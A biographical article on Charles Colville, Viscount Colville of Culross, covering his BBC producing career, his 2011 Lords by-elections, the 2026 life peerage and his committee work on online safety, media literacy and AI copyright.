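# Charles Colville, Viscount Colville of Culross: television producer and crossbench peer

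## From local newspapers to television documentaries

Charles Colville, 5th Viscount Colville of Culross (born 1959), is a British television producer and director and a member of the House of Lords. The Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament; it revises bills but usually gives way to the elected House of Commons. Colville is a crossbencher, meaning he belongs to no political party. He has also served on select committees, small cross-party groups that take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations to the government. He inherited his title in 2010 and entered the Lords in 2011, and by then he had spent more than twenty years at the BBC.

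### News and current affairs

Colville began his career in local newspapers. During the 1980s he reported for the Ludlow Advertiser, in Shropshire, and Berrow's Worcester Journal, a weekly that traces its origins to 1690.

The fullest record of his working life from 1989 onwards is UK Parliament's page *Viscount Colville of Culross*, which lists his posts outside politics and their dates. He was the BBC's Moscow producer from 1989 to 1992 and its New York producer from 1992 to 1994. A producer finds the story and the people to interview, arranges the filming, manages the budget and oversees the edit. In a foreign bureau, this mostly means working beside the correspondent who appears on screen. He held the Moscow post during the failed coup of August 1991 and the end of the Soviet Union that December, but the page lists only job titles and years, not the reports he worked on.

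He was then a producer and day editor on Newsnight, BBC Two's weeknight current affairs programme, from 1994 to 1999. A day editor runs a single edition, choosing the stories in the morning, assigning reporters and producers, setting the running order, and redoing it if bigger news breaks in the evening. The programme's overall editor oversees its direction from week to week. From 1999 to 2004 Colville was a producer on The Money Programme, BBC Two's business series, which had longer deadlines.

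The dates of Colville's jobs overlap. Besides the posts above, UK Parliament lists him as a BBC Television producer/director from 1990 to 2016, a period that begins while he was in Moscow. It also lists him as a BBC director from 2000 and as a journalist in science and history from 2009, both with no end date. These entries appear to describe one long employment, some more broadly than others.

### Science documentaries

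In 2004 Colville moved to Horizon, the BBC's long-running science documentary series. Parliament lists him as a Horizon producer from 2004 to 2009. He was also a senior producer in BBC Science from 2005 to 2010. ScreenSearch's *Where to watch Charles Colville in the UK*, a streaming guide, lists him as a director of "Horizon (1964)", but 1964 is the year the series began. elCinema's *Biographies* lists him on Horizon from 2009 to 2016. Neither filmography names an episode. Parliament's dates are safer for the staff job, though he may well have directed occasional editions later.

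By this stage he was directing as well as producing. A director decides what to film and how, works with the presenter and crew on location, and then shapes the footage with a film editor. In factual television one person often does both jobs and is called a "producer/director". A series usually has several producer/directors, each making one or two episodes. A series producer oversees them and is responsible for the whole series, including making the episodes fit together. An executive producer oversees the series producer, deals with the channel and makes the final decisions on the film.

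Colville has a directing credit on *The Incredible Human Journey*, a five-part series that BBC Two showed in May and June 2009. Video Detective's database entry for the series lists four directors, David Stewart, Colville, Peter Oxley and Philip Smith, but doesn't match them to episodes. Colville probably directed one episode, possibly two.

Alice Roberts, then an anatomist at the University of Bristol, presented the series, which covered how modern humans left Africa and settled the rest of the world. According to the University of Bristol's *Where it all began*, the first episode took Roberts to the Great Rift Valley in Ethiopia, the site of what were then the earliest known remains of our species. In Cape Town, the geneticist Raj Ramesar explained that everyone who is not African descends from a single group that left the continent around 70,000 years ago. The second episode followed Evenki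 nomads in Siberia to see how people survive extreme cold, and used one of the world's oldest sewing needles to suggest how early humans did so. It also discussed a contested theory that the Chinese have a separate ancestry, which contradicts the account that Ramesar's genetics supports. For the third episode, the production unveiled a reconstruction of the face of the earliest known European. The Bristol climate researchers Joy Singarayer and Paul Valdes advised on past climates and supplied the computer simulations that Roberts showed on screen.

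*Orbit: Earth's Extraordinary Journey*, shown on BBC Two in March 2012, followed the Earth through a year's orbit of the Sun. Kate Humble and the physicist Helen Czerski presented it. The first of its three episodes ran from July to the December solstice, the second ran from January to the March equinox, and the third dealt with the tilt of the Earth's axis and the extreme weather that results. Video Detective's *Orbit* lists Colville as one of three directors and one of seven producers, under the executive producer Jonathan Renouf. Three directors for three episodes suggests one each, but again the entry doesn't match directors to episodes, so none of the reviews can be taken as a verdict on Colville's own work.

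The reviews were mixed at best, and the critics disagreed about what was wrong. In *TV review*, a column for Times Higher Education, Day (2012) complained cheerfully that the facts and figures came so fast that they caused vertigo. In the first episode, Humble watched the Sun set in northern Norway for the first time in 64 days. Czerski sent a balloon with four cameras and a GPS tracker 20,000 metres up, and chased it by car until it came down at more than 100 miles an hour. Czerski also tried to throw a ball straight while standing on a spinning roundabout to demonstrate the Coriolis effect, by which the Earth's rotation turns winds to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern.

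The Independent's *The Weekend's Viewing* had the opposite complaint. Its critic counted the superlatives, judged the explanations to be not much above primary-school level, and wanted the presenters to calm down and get to the facts. Both reviewers wondered why the programme needed two presenters. Their disagreement perhaps reflects the brief of a BBC science producer in those years, which was to present real physics to a very large audience with spectacle such as parachuting.

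### History films

Colville became a senior producer in BBC History in 2010, another post with no end date. The two one-off documentaries from 2013 are the best evidence of how well he could handle a subject, because a director's credit on a one-off covers the whole film. He was already a member of the Lords when he made them.

*Why the Industrial Revolution Happened Here* was broadcast on BBC Two on 14 January 2013. In the hour-long film, Jeremy Black, a historian at the University of Exeter, asked why industrialisation began when it did, and why in Britain. Prime Video, which distributes the film, phrases the second question as why it wasn't France or the United States. The University of Exeter's *Why the Industrial Revolution happened explored in TV documentary* (2013) gives Black's reasons. Britain had coal, a seemingly unlimited source of power, and a liberal political climate in which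 engineers and industrialists could meet and trade ideas. It also had a growing consumer market, which the film explored through the potter Josiah Wedgwood, and an empire, for which Black travelled to Antigua.

The sources roughly agree on Colville's role in this film. Prime Video credits him as director and, with Michael Tuft, as producer. TV Guide UK's *Why the Industrial Revolution Happened Here* lists Colville as producer and Tuft as executive producer. This is probably more exact, since streaming services tend to group everyone with "producer" in their title under one heading.

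Four months later, on 24 May 2013, BBC Two showed *Henry VIII's Enforcer: The Rise and Fall of Thomas Cromwell*. Cromwell rose from poor beginnings to become Henry's chief minister and was executed in July 1540. The presenter, the Oxford historian Diarmaid MacCulloch, argued that Cromwell, mostly remembered as a corrupt and ruthless fixer, was a principled evangelical whose religious and parliamentary revolution laid the foundations of the modern British state. TV24's *Henry VIII's Enforcer* lists Colville as director, while TV Guide UK's *Henry VIII's Enforcer* lists him as producer and Chris Granlund as executive producer. Together, the listings suggest that Colville had the usual combined role of producer/director.

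Time Out's review, *Henry VIII’s Enforcer*, called the film very watchable and admired MacCulloch's relish, but found his case for Cromwell's purity of vision unconvincing. The reviewer objected that Cromwell began the break with Rome only so that the king could get a divorce, and that he was the first minister to outlaw sex between men. The reviewer also thought his reform of the Poor Law was closer in spirit to Iain Duncan Smith, the minister then cutting benefits, than to Clement Attlee, whose government built the welfare state. These are objections to MacCulloch's thesis, which a director doesn't write. A director is responsible for whether an hour of revisionist argument about Tudor administration holds an audience, and the review was favourable on that.

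A few more history credits appear only in the filmography databases. ScreenSearch lists Colville as producer of *Normans of the South* (2010) and director of *Roundhead or Cavalier: Which One Are You?* (2012). His elCinema filmography includes *Sex and the Church* (2015), another MacCulloch project, so the two may have worked together on more than the Cromwell film.

### The bomb film and the move to independent companies

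*Britain's Nuclear Bomb: The Inside Story*, which BBC Four showed during the 2017 general election campaign, combined science and history. The evidence for Colville's credit is weaker than for the 2013 films. The Movie Browser and ScreenSearch both list him as director, but both are aggregators, and The Movie Browser draws on a database that volunteers edit. The credit is plausible because the programme came from BBC Science, his old department.

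The film told how Britain built an atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb largely alone. British and émigré scientists had done much of the early theory, and Churchill agreed to let the Americans take over the work during the war. In 1946 the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear information with anyone, including Britain. The British tested their own atomic bomb off north-western Australia in 1952 and their first megaton hydrogen bomb in 1957, in a test codenamed Grapple X. After that the Americans agreed to work with them again.

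The production had access to Aldermaston, the secret weapons research site, to newly released footage of the tests, and to the veterans, some of whom had never spoken publicly before. The Arts Desk's four-star review, *Britain's Nuclear Bomb*, focused on the veterans. Ken Johnston, a former chief scientist at Aldermaston, explained implosion, in which explosives around a ball of nuclear material go off at the same instant and crush it until it detonates. Vic Goodwin, a trainee at the Windscale reactor in the 1950s, recalled picking up spilled radioactive fuel with a shovel. In another story, a Vauxhall carrying canisters of plutonium broke down at night outside a south London pub. The reviewer's one real reservation was that the film never discussed whether Britain should have accepted that it was no longer a global power and spent the money on something else.

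Colville's general BBC entry ends in 2016. That year he took two BBC courses, one in surviving hostile regions and one in single-camera self-shooting, where the director also operates the camera. Both are useful to someone about to work outside a large organisation. From then on he was a series producer for other companies and channels, in charge of whole runs of programmes:

| Company or channel | Years as series producer |
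|---|---|
| ITN Productions | 2016 to 2017 |
| RAW TV | 2017 to 2018 |
| CNN | 2018 to 2019 |
| Arrow Media | from 2018, no end date |
| Smithsonian Channel | 2019 to 2021 |
| GTV | 2019 to 2021, and 2022 to 2023 |

Some of these names are production companies and others are channels that buy programmes, so two overlapping entries may describe the same job. That could be true of the Smithsonian Channel and GTV between 2019 and 2021. The only title from these years in the filmographies is *WWII Battles in Color* (2021), with Colville as producer.

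In *charles colville*, on a recruitment site for the television industry, Colville lists his strengths as innovative filming, interviewing and long experience with presenters, which fits his credits well enough. He also calls himself an "award winning" producer/director, but he names no award there, and none of the listings or reviews of his programmes mentions one.

The last television post listed on Colville's UK Parliament page ended in 2023, so for most of his first twelve years in the Lords he was still working in the industry whose regulation he was debating there.

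## Winning, losing and regaining a seat in the House of Lords

### A title without a seat

Colville's father Mark, the 4th Viscount, was a judge and former Home Office minister who sat in the Lords until his death on 8 April 2010. Colville inherited the title but not the seat, because the House of Lords Act 1999 had ended the automatic right of hereditary peers to sit in the chamber. As a compromise, the Act kept 92 places for them. Two went with the ceremonial offices of Earl Marshal and Lord Great Chamberlain, and peers elected the holders of the other 90. According to *Hereditary peers* (2018), a briefing by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected second chamber, 667 hereditary peers lost their right to sit.

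Mark Colville won one of the 90 seats in 1999, which made him an "elected hereditary peer", but he could not pass the seat on to his heir. From late 2002, the death of a seat's holder led to a by-election in which any hereditary peer on an official register could stand. Only the sitting hereditary peers of the relevant party or group could vote for 75 of the seats, while the whole House voted for the other 15, including life peers, whose titles and seats cannot be inherited.

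Mark Colville held a crossbench seat, so only 29 people could vote for his successor. According to Parallel Parliament (2010), a website that republishes the official record, 26 of them cast valid ballots and the Earl of Clancarty won. The result was announced in June 2010. Charles Colville was not among the 24 candidates.

By then many peers wanted to end these by-elections. Six days after the Clancarty result, Lord Steel of Aikwood, a former Liberal leader, asked the government to let the House decide on several reforms, including abolishing them. UK Parliament's *House of Lords Reform* (2010) records that he won the vote by 44 to 29, defeating the government. But the by-elections continued, and Colville stood in the next crossbench one.

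### The two counts of 2011

That by-election took place in May 2011, after the death of Lord Monson. Fourteen candidates stood, and 27 of the 28 eligible voters took part. The House of Lords' *Crossbench Hereditary Peers' By-Election, May 2011* (2011) sets out each stage of the count and the rules of the alternative vote, the system the Lords used.

Voters rank as many candidates as they like. A candidate with at least half of the first preferences wins at once. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the voter's next choice among the remaining candidates. This repeats until someone has at least half of the remaining votes. Ballots with no preferences left are removed from the count, so the number of votes needed to win can fall.

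Seven of the 14 candidates had no first preferences and went out immediately. The other seven fared as follows:

| Stage of the count | Earl of Lytton | Duke of Somerset | Viscount Colville | Lord Cromwell | Earl of Oxford and Asquith | Earl of Shaftesbury | Earl of Drogheda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After 1st transfer | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | out |
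| After 2nd transfer | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | out | out | |
| After 3rd transfer | 11 | 9 | 7 | out | | | |
| After 4th transfer | 15 | 9 | out | | | | |

A candidate initially needed 14 votes to win. The Earl of Drogheda's single ballot went to Somerset. The two candidates with two votes each were then eliminated together, and two of their ballots went to Lytton and two to Somerset. Of Lord Cromwell's three ballots, two went to Lytton and one to Colville. This left Colville last of the three remaining candidates, with seven votes. When he was eliminated, four of his ballots went to Lytton, none went to Somerset, and three had no further usable preference. With only 24 ballots still in play, Lytton needed 12 votes and won by 15 to 9.

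Colville had started one vote behind the winner, but he received only one of the eight ballots transferred from other candidates while he was still in the race.

He had another chance two months later. Lord Ampthill, also a crossbencher, had died on 23 April 2011, and his seat was one of the 15 that the whole House filled. The rules gave the Lords three months to hold a by-election, according to UK Parliament's *By-election in the House of Lords* (2013), and peers voted on 19 July.

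The House of Lords' *By-elections to replace six hereditary peers* (2021) explains that in 1999 the House filled these 15 places from among peers who were ready to serve as Deputy Speakers or in other offices. The House did not expect later by-election winners to do the same. Under an informal agreement, each vacancy would go to someone from the previous holder's party or group. In theory any of the 20 candidates could win in July 2011, but in practice the contest was between the crossbenchers, who took 227 of the 313 first preferences.

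*Today's by-election*, a post on Lib Dem Voice, a website for Liberal Democrats, reports that voting ran from 10am to 8pm in the Queen's Robing Room, after a hustings and an exchange of short written statements. In his hustings speech, the Earl of Carlisle told a story about Lord Ampthill's time in charge of the Lords' catering, when several peers got food poisoning and Ampthill blamed eggs borrowed from the Commons. Carlisle said that bills from the Commons needed checking too. In a comment under the post, Tony Greaves, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that many of his colleagues did not understand the alternative vote. A senior Conservative had once asked him whether ranking a friend second instead of first would help the friend. It would not, because a second preference counts only after the voter's first choice has been eliminated.

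The electorate was 769 and 316 peers voted, three of whom spoiled their ballots. Colville led on first preferences by a single vote, and after ten rounds of transfers he and the Duke of Somerset were level. The table leaves out the 14 candidates who had gone by then:

| Candidate | First preferences | Count 11 | Count 12 | Count 13 | Count 14 | Count 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscount Colville of Culross | 77 | 81 | 88 | 94 | 101 | 126 |
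| Duke of Somerset | 76 | 81 | 86 | 91 | 98 | 104 |
| Lord Hacking | 52 | 59 | 60 | 66 | 73 | out |
| Earl of Stockton | 28 | 33 | 33 | 38 | out | |
| Lord Kennet | 17 | 26 | 26 | out | | |
| Earl of Shaftesbury | 12 | 18 | out | | | |

This time the transfers favoured Colville. He took a narrow lead when the Earl of Shaftesbury's ballots were transferred, and led by only three votes when Lord Hacking, a fellow crossbencher, was eliminated. Of Hacking's 73 ballots, 25 went to Colville, six went to Somerset and 42 ranked neither. By the end, 83 ballots ranked no remaining candidate, so Colville won with 126 votes, about two-fifths of the valid total.

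The Clerk of the Parliaments, the most senior official in the Lords, announced the result the next day (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 20th July 2011*, 2011), and Colville became a member on 25 July. Several of his opponents kept trying and later won seats. Cromwell and Somerset won crossbench by-elections in 2014, and Hacking returned in 2021 as a Labour peer.

### Arguments over the by-elections

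Darren Hughes, chief executive of the Electoral Reform Society, objected on democratic grounds to a 2017 crossbench by-election in which Lord Vaux of Harrowden won a seat for life with 16 of 27 votes (Hughes, 2017, *The results come in for the UK's most bizarre and elitist election*). Candidates had outnumbered voters in four by-elections, including a Labour one with 11 candidates and three voters. No woman had ever entered the Lords through a by-election. A year later, the Electoral Reform Society counted 211 people on the register of possible candidates, one of them a woman.

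Colville had an electorate of 769, most of them life peers, whereas Vaux had been chosen by a handful of fellow aristocrats. But candidates still needed an inherited title, and most such titles pass only to men.

Lord Kennet, one of the Liberal Democrats whom Colville beat, defended his candidacy to Lib Dem Voice. He said that he had a constitutional right to stand, and that a new generation of disinterested hereditary peers could bring a fresh approach to the reforms the House needed. He also supported the plan of Nick Clegg, then Deputy Prime Minister, for a mostly elected chamber, which would have removed the seat he was seeking. He was arguing that hereditary peers can be useful while they are in the House, which is a weak defence of the system itself.

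Defenders of the by-elections more often relied on the bargain of 1999, under which the remaining hereditary peers were to stay until Parliament agreed on a fuller reform. Oddly, Hughes also gave them some support by writing that the Prime Minister alone picks most members of the Lords and that this invites cronyism. By-election winners did not owe their seats to a party leader. That independence has some value in a crossbencher, but it is an argument for independent members rather than for choosing them by ancestry.

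### Interns and freelancers

Colville made his maiden speech on 3 November 2011, in a debate on the creative industries. Baroness Bonham-Carter of Yarnbury, who opened the debate, had worked with him at Newsnight. She counted four former Newsnight people in the House and suggested that they start their own party (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 3rd November 2011*, 2011). Lord Fowler, a Conservative, said that members remembered Colville's father with great affection.

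Colville raised the problem of unpaid internships in the media in the speech. Five days later, he argued in a commentary for Exaro News, an investigative website, that reliance on interns threatened the vitality of the creative industries. Working for nothing, often in London, is hardest for people whose families can't support them, so recruiting through unpaid placements narrows the range of people who enter the industry.

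Peers always compliment a maiden speech, so the praise isn't much of a guide to its quality, but the responses do show what other members took from it. The Labour peer Lord Hollick, in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries Debate* (2011), picked out the internships and a passage on the media's role in a democracy. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, also Labour, thought it one of the best of the year and, according to Parallel Parliament, used the language of camera shots to describe how it moved between personal experience and wider questions. The speaker who gave the closing reply, also on Parallel Parliament, was more cautious about the substance, agreeing that unpaid internships were a pressing problem but wanting a balance between keeping such openings available and preventing exploitation.

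The legal difficulty is mostly enforcement. Many unpaid interns already count as "workers" in law, which entitles them to the minimum wage, but an intern whose employer disagrees may have to go to court to prove it. Few people starting out in a small industry will want to sue a company in it. In 2017 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill to change this. According to the Institute of Employment Rights' *Lords seek govt backing to ban unpaid internships* (2017), the bill would have treated every intern as a worker after four weeks, without the intern having to prove it.

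Holmes tried again in 2025 with an amendment on internships to the government's Employment Rights Bill. He couldn't attend the debate on 3 June, so Colville introduced the amendment for him. Colville also asked how many employers the authorities had prosecuted over unpaid internships.

Lord Katz, a government whip who had spoken for ministers in the debate, replied by letter on 19 June. He reported 21 successful prosecutions and one caution for underpaying the minimum wage between 2007/08 and 2022/23 (Katz, 2025, *Employment Rights Bill*). That is little more than one prosecution a year for all kinds of underpayment. HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces the minimum wage, had no separate figure for interns, so Colville's question went unanswered.

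Katz said the government reserved prosecution for the most serious cases and also used other penalties. On 29 May it had published the names of 518 employers that had underpaid their staff. Eighteen were listed at least partly because they had got someone's employment status wrong, including in cases involving unpaid interns. Such employers have to repay the money and can face a penalty of up to 200 per cent.

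The figures don't show how common the abuse is, because 18 employers out of 518 could mean that few companies break the law on interns or that few interns complain. Katz argued that the law was already clear, since an employer can't avoid the minimum wage by calling a worker an intern. He said legislation alone would not solve the problem and offered a consultation on unpaid internships and work experience. The bill became law that December without a ban on unpaid internships.

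On 23 July, later in the bill's passage, Colville backed amendments on behalf of freelancers, on whom television depends heavily. Unlike interns, who may have a right to the minimum wage that nobody enforces, freelancers who are genuinely self-employed have no such right.

### Presiding over the House

By this time Colville was also taking turns chairing proceedings in the House. UK Parliament lists him as a Deputy Chairman of Committees from 12 June 2023 and as a Deputy Speaker from 16 April 2024. He had won one of the 15 seats originally meant for peers willing to do this work, although as a by-election winner he was not obliged to do it.

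The Lord Speaker presides over the House from the Woolsack, a large red seat stuffed with wool, and a panel of Deputy Speakers fills in during the many hours when the Lord Speaker is elsewhere. When the House goes into committee to examine a bill line by line, one of a panel of Deputy Chairmen presides. Whoever is in the chair calls the amendments in order, puts each question to the members and announces the result of any division.

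A presiding officer in the Lords has far less power than the Speaker of the Commons, and cannot choose who speaks next or call a member to order. Members are supposed to regulate themselves, with some help from the whips. In the debate in which Colville made his maiden speech, for instance, Baroness Garden of Frognal, a government whip, reminded members to stop after six minutes. Deputies can speak and vote when they are not presiding, so Colville was still able to introduce the internship amendment in 2025.

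### The end of the hereditary seats and the life peerage

The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 abolished the hereditary seats that the 1999 compromise had kept. The Lords had suspended by-elections in 2024 while Parliament debated the change, and 11 seats were already empty. Colville's membership ended on 29 April 2026, as did his two presiding posts and his committee work.

Colville was out of the House of Lords for less than six weeks. In May the government announced 26 new life peerages, including one for him. *Crown Office* (2026), a notice in the London Gazette, the government's official journal, records that on 8 June the King made him Baron Colville of Waveney, of Geldeston in the County of Norfolk. That morning Lord Russell of Liverpool, another crossbencher, who had won a by-election in 2014, had received a life peerage as Baron Russell of Kiloran.

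The King creates life peers on the Prime Minister's advice, so Colville has now held a seat by both methods that Hughes criticised in 2017. His new seat does not depend on his ancestry, and his heirs will not inherit the barony.

The 2026 Act removed hereditary peers' seats but not their titles, so Colville kept his viscountcy and the lesser titles he had inherited with it. His new life barony entitles him to sit in the House. UK Parliament still gives his full title as "The Viscount Colville of Culross" because a viscount ranks above a baron, and a peer with more than one title normally uses the highest. He became a Deputy Chairman of Committees again on 22 June, two weeks after receiving the life peerage.

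## Committee work on the media, online regulation and AI

### How an inquiry runs

Colville has done much of his work on technology and broadcasting in select committees, which have to persuade ministers because they cannot change the law themselves. He has served longest on the Communications and Digital Committee (formerly the Communications Committee), which covers the media, the creative industries and digital policy.

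One of the committee's recent inquiries concerns the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal material and protecting children from harmful material. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Minutes of the 7th Meeting* (2026), members considered a draft call for evidence, an open invitation to send written submissions, on 21 July 2026. The committee's website dates the call to 27 July. It has 14 questions, according to Lewis Silkin's *House of Lords committee seeks views on Online Safety Act* (2026). Hearings began on 1 September. They are usually public, and staff publish transcripts.

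After the hearings, the staff draft a report, which the members amend and agree in private. The government is supposed to reply in writing within two months, and can reject every recommendation. Finally, the House debates the report, with the committee's chair opening and a minister answering. The debate can come months after publication. The committee published a report on media literacy in July 2025, and the Lords debated it in March 2026.

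The whole committee is responsible for a report, so the evidence of Colville's own views comes from his questions to witnesses and his speeches.

UK Parliament lists Colville as a member of the Communications and Digital Committee from 27 June 2017 to 19 January 2022. He then moved to a temporary committee on the Fraud Act 2006 and digital fraud, which reported in November 2022. It wanted companies to face prosecution for failing to prevent fraud, and Parliament created such an offence for large organisations in 2023. UK Parliament also lists him on a committee on preterm birth from January to November 2024, and again on the Communications and Digital Committee from 30 January 2025 to 29 April 2026, when he lost his hereditary seat.

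The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2026) record that members had agreed by 2 June to invite Colville to their private meetings until his "formal reappointment". He received his life peerage on 8 June. The transcript of the committee's *BBC charter renewal* (2026) shows that by 15 July he was sitting as a member again, at a hearing with the BBC's chair and director general.

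### Internet regulation and the Online Safety Act

When the committee began an inquiry into internet regulation in 2018, more than a dozen regulators had some responsibility for the online world, but none oversaw all of it. The large platforms mostly wrote and enforced their own rules. The committee's March 2019 report, *Regulating in a Digital World*, proposed a common set of principles and a new Digital Authority to co-ordinate the regulators. It also recommended that platforms have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm. The committee thought Ofcom should enforce this duty, at least at first, because the need was urgent.

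The government published its own plan, the Online Harms White Paper, a month later. It also proposed a duty of care, but left open whether an existing or a new regulator would enforce it. Colville supported the duty when the Lords debated the plan on 30 April, and argued for acting immediately because a new regulator would take time to set up.

In the debate recorded in Hansard as *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019), Colville's reservations were mostly those of a journalist. The White Paper listed "disinformation" and "violent content" among the harms without defining them tightly. He worried that people being investigated by reporters could accuse the reporters of fake news and disrupt their research. His example was stories about the side effects of drugs, which use users' comments as part of the evidence. He also thought a broad definition of violent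 content might lead platforms to remove footage of police tackling voters during the Catalan independence referendum. For readers' comments on news sites, he preferred to extend the powers of the existing press and broadcasting regulators.

The final Act largely met these objections. It exempts news publishers' articles and the comments beneath them, and ministers dropped planned duties covering material that was legal but harmful to adults. But news organisations had lobbied hard for the exemption, so Colville's speech can't explain much of the change.

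In the 12 June debate on the committee's report, he concentrated on algorithms. The committee had asked the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, to write a code of practice on them. Colville welcomed the ICO's early work on explaining decisions made by AI, but pointed out that companies could ignore guidelines. He also raised a gap in data protection law, which let people challenge a decision made by a machine alone but not one that involved a human. The gap was potentially large because many AI systems make a recommendation that a person then approves. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 partly closed it by counting a decision as solely automated when no human has any *meaningful* involvement, although the same Act loosened the limits on automated decisions more generally.

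His other subject that year was gaming addiction, which he raised in January, April and June. In the January debate, he described a 15-year-old he called Troy, who played for up to 15 hours a day and threatened suicide when his mother tried to restrict it. Colville admitted that such cases were anecdotal and that doctors had no agreed way of measuring the problem, but he still wanted official ratings for how addictive games were, perhaps from the Gambling Commission. He pointed to games in Asia that warned players how long they had been playing or cut them off. The committee made a milder recommendation, that games and entertainment platforms should record the time people spent on them and remind heavy users with pop-up notices. The White Paper had found too little evidence of harm to justify requirements on companies. A minister was sympathetic in April, but by June Colville could point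 to nothing that had come of it.

Ministers never created the Digital Authority. Three regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, set up a much weaker voluntary forum in 2020 to co-ordinate their work. The government confirmed Ofcom as the regulator for the duty of care in December 2020, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023.

On 10 December 2024, during a debate on the reuse of personal data for scientific research, Colville reminded ministers that he had sat on the Communications Committee when it produced "one of the original reports on this", according to Hansard. He said its members had acted because of a lack of ethics in technology and social media companies.

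The Lords report was one of several calls for online regulation. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had been developing the idea of a duty of care for platforms at the Carnegie UK Trust since 2018, and a Commons committee was also pressing for regulation. The Lords report probably added weight to a proposal that was already on its way to ministers. It also advised using Ofcom, which the government later did.

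### Children and social media

By January 2026 many peers thought the Online Safety Act had not done enough for children. Lord Nash, a Conservative, proposed an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to keep under-16s off social media. In the part of his 21 January speech preserved in UK Parliament's record, Colville said he was appalled by the stories he had heard but had concerns about the amendment. He instead backed changes to the Act, including "safety by design", under which companies have to reduce a service's risks as they build it, and stronger action by Ofcom against platforms that breach their own risk assessments.

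The Lords passed the Nash amendment, and by the summer the government was planning its own restrictions. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) is the uncorrected transcript of the first hearing of its inquiry into the Act. In it, Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said children thought the law had made no difference. Most of those she asked opposed a ban, but they wanted adults to protect them and worried about algorithms, strangers in games and being unable to spend less time online. She thought Ofcom had interpreted the Act too narrowly, as a law about content.

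Colville asked de Souza how Ofcom could bring children's views into its enforcement, since she had complained that it gave too much weight to the cost to business. She suggested writing to every child in the country to explain Ofcom's children's code, and asking them each year whether they felt safer. Such a survey would measure how safe children feel, which may differ from how safe they are. But de Souza had few other ways to judge the Act, because Ofcom had refused to show her the platforms' risk assessments. She asked the committee to help her get them.

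### Public service broadcasting and trusted news

Broadcasters such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4 must by law provide news and other programmes for the public, and in return they get prominent positions in traditional television guides. By 2019 these positions mattered less, because viewers were choosing programmes from the menus of smart televisions and set-top boxes, which the rules did not cover. On 4 February that year, Colville complained in the Lords that Sky's Q box favoured Sky's own services and that manufacturers had made deals to favour Netflix. Lord Ashton of Hyde replied for the government that ministers would legislate if Ofcom proposed changes (Hansard).

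The committee's report, *Public service broadcasting: as vital as ever*, followed in November 2019. It recommended extending the prominence rules to on-demand services. It also objected to the private negotiations in which ministers and the BBC had settled the licence fee, the household charge that funds most of the BBC. It proposed an independent commission to advise on the fee, but the government did not set one up. In January 2022 ministers announced the next settlement themselves and froze the fee for two years.

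Shortly before that freeze, on 2 December 2021, Colville warned about large staff cuts in BBC news and current affairs and cuts to drama, arts and history programmes (Hansard, *BBC*, 2021).

The committee had more success with prominence, though it had to wait almost five years. The Media Act 2024 requires the main television platforms to make public service broadcasters' apps easy to find. By then many younger viewers were watching YouTube, and Ofcom later recommended more prominence and fair terms for the broadcasters there too. Colville raised this recommendation in March 2026, in a debate on the committee's media literacy report. Baroness Twycross, a minister, had recently said that the government was considering it, and he asked for more detail.

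Media literacy is the ability to find information and judge whether to trust it. Baroness Keeley, who became chair in early 2025, made it the subject of her first inquiry and opened the debate on the committee's report by calling for national leadership, more responsibility from platforms and better teaching in schools, according to Hansard's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026).

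Colville's speech in Hansard's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026) was about where people get their news. He cited a study in which European public broadcasters found problems with 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news, including satire presented as fact and words added to direct quotations. The broadcasters tested assistants from 2025, so the exact figure will soon be out of date. He wanted Google to name and link to its sources whenever an AI summary appears above its search results.

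His most specific request concerned a scheme the Guardian Foundation had described to the committee. Through it, nearly 1,500 young people learned to spot fake news and then trained more than 5,000 other students, but the government stopped funding it at the end of 2024. On the day of the debate, the government published its own media literacy plan, which included a new duty for the BBC. Colville said the duty would have no effect without funding.

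### AI and copyright

Developers train AI models on large amounts of writing, images and music, much of it under copyright. In late 2024 the government consulted on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material. The exception would have let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. Most of the creative industries rejected the plan, and Parliament then required the government to report on its progress, as SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) explains.

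The committee started its hearings on 4 November 2025 with witnesses from organisations representing photographers, authors, musicians and news publishers. Colville was present, according to the transcript in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025). He also attended on 9 December, when the committee heard from technology trade bodies and then from technical specialists. He was at the final hearing on 13 January 2026, when the committee heard from two Secretaries of State, Liz Kendall for technology and Lisa Nandy for culture, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026). The committee heard 21 witnesses over seven sessions, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

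The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* on 6 March 2026. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee thought the problem was that developers were using protected work without a licence and disclosing little about it. It did not think copyright law was out of date.

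They therefore asked the government to rule out the opt-out exception and to take what Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) calls a "licensing-first" approach, in which developers get permission and usually pay. They also wanted a legal duty to disclose training data in more detail than the general summaries EU law requires. Licensing depends heavily on disclosure, because an author who cannot find out whether a company has used their book will struggle to charge for it or to sue. Developers object that detailed disclosure could reveal trade secrets. A strict rule in one country may also be hard to enforce, since developers can train their models abroad.

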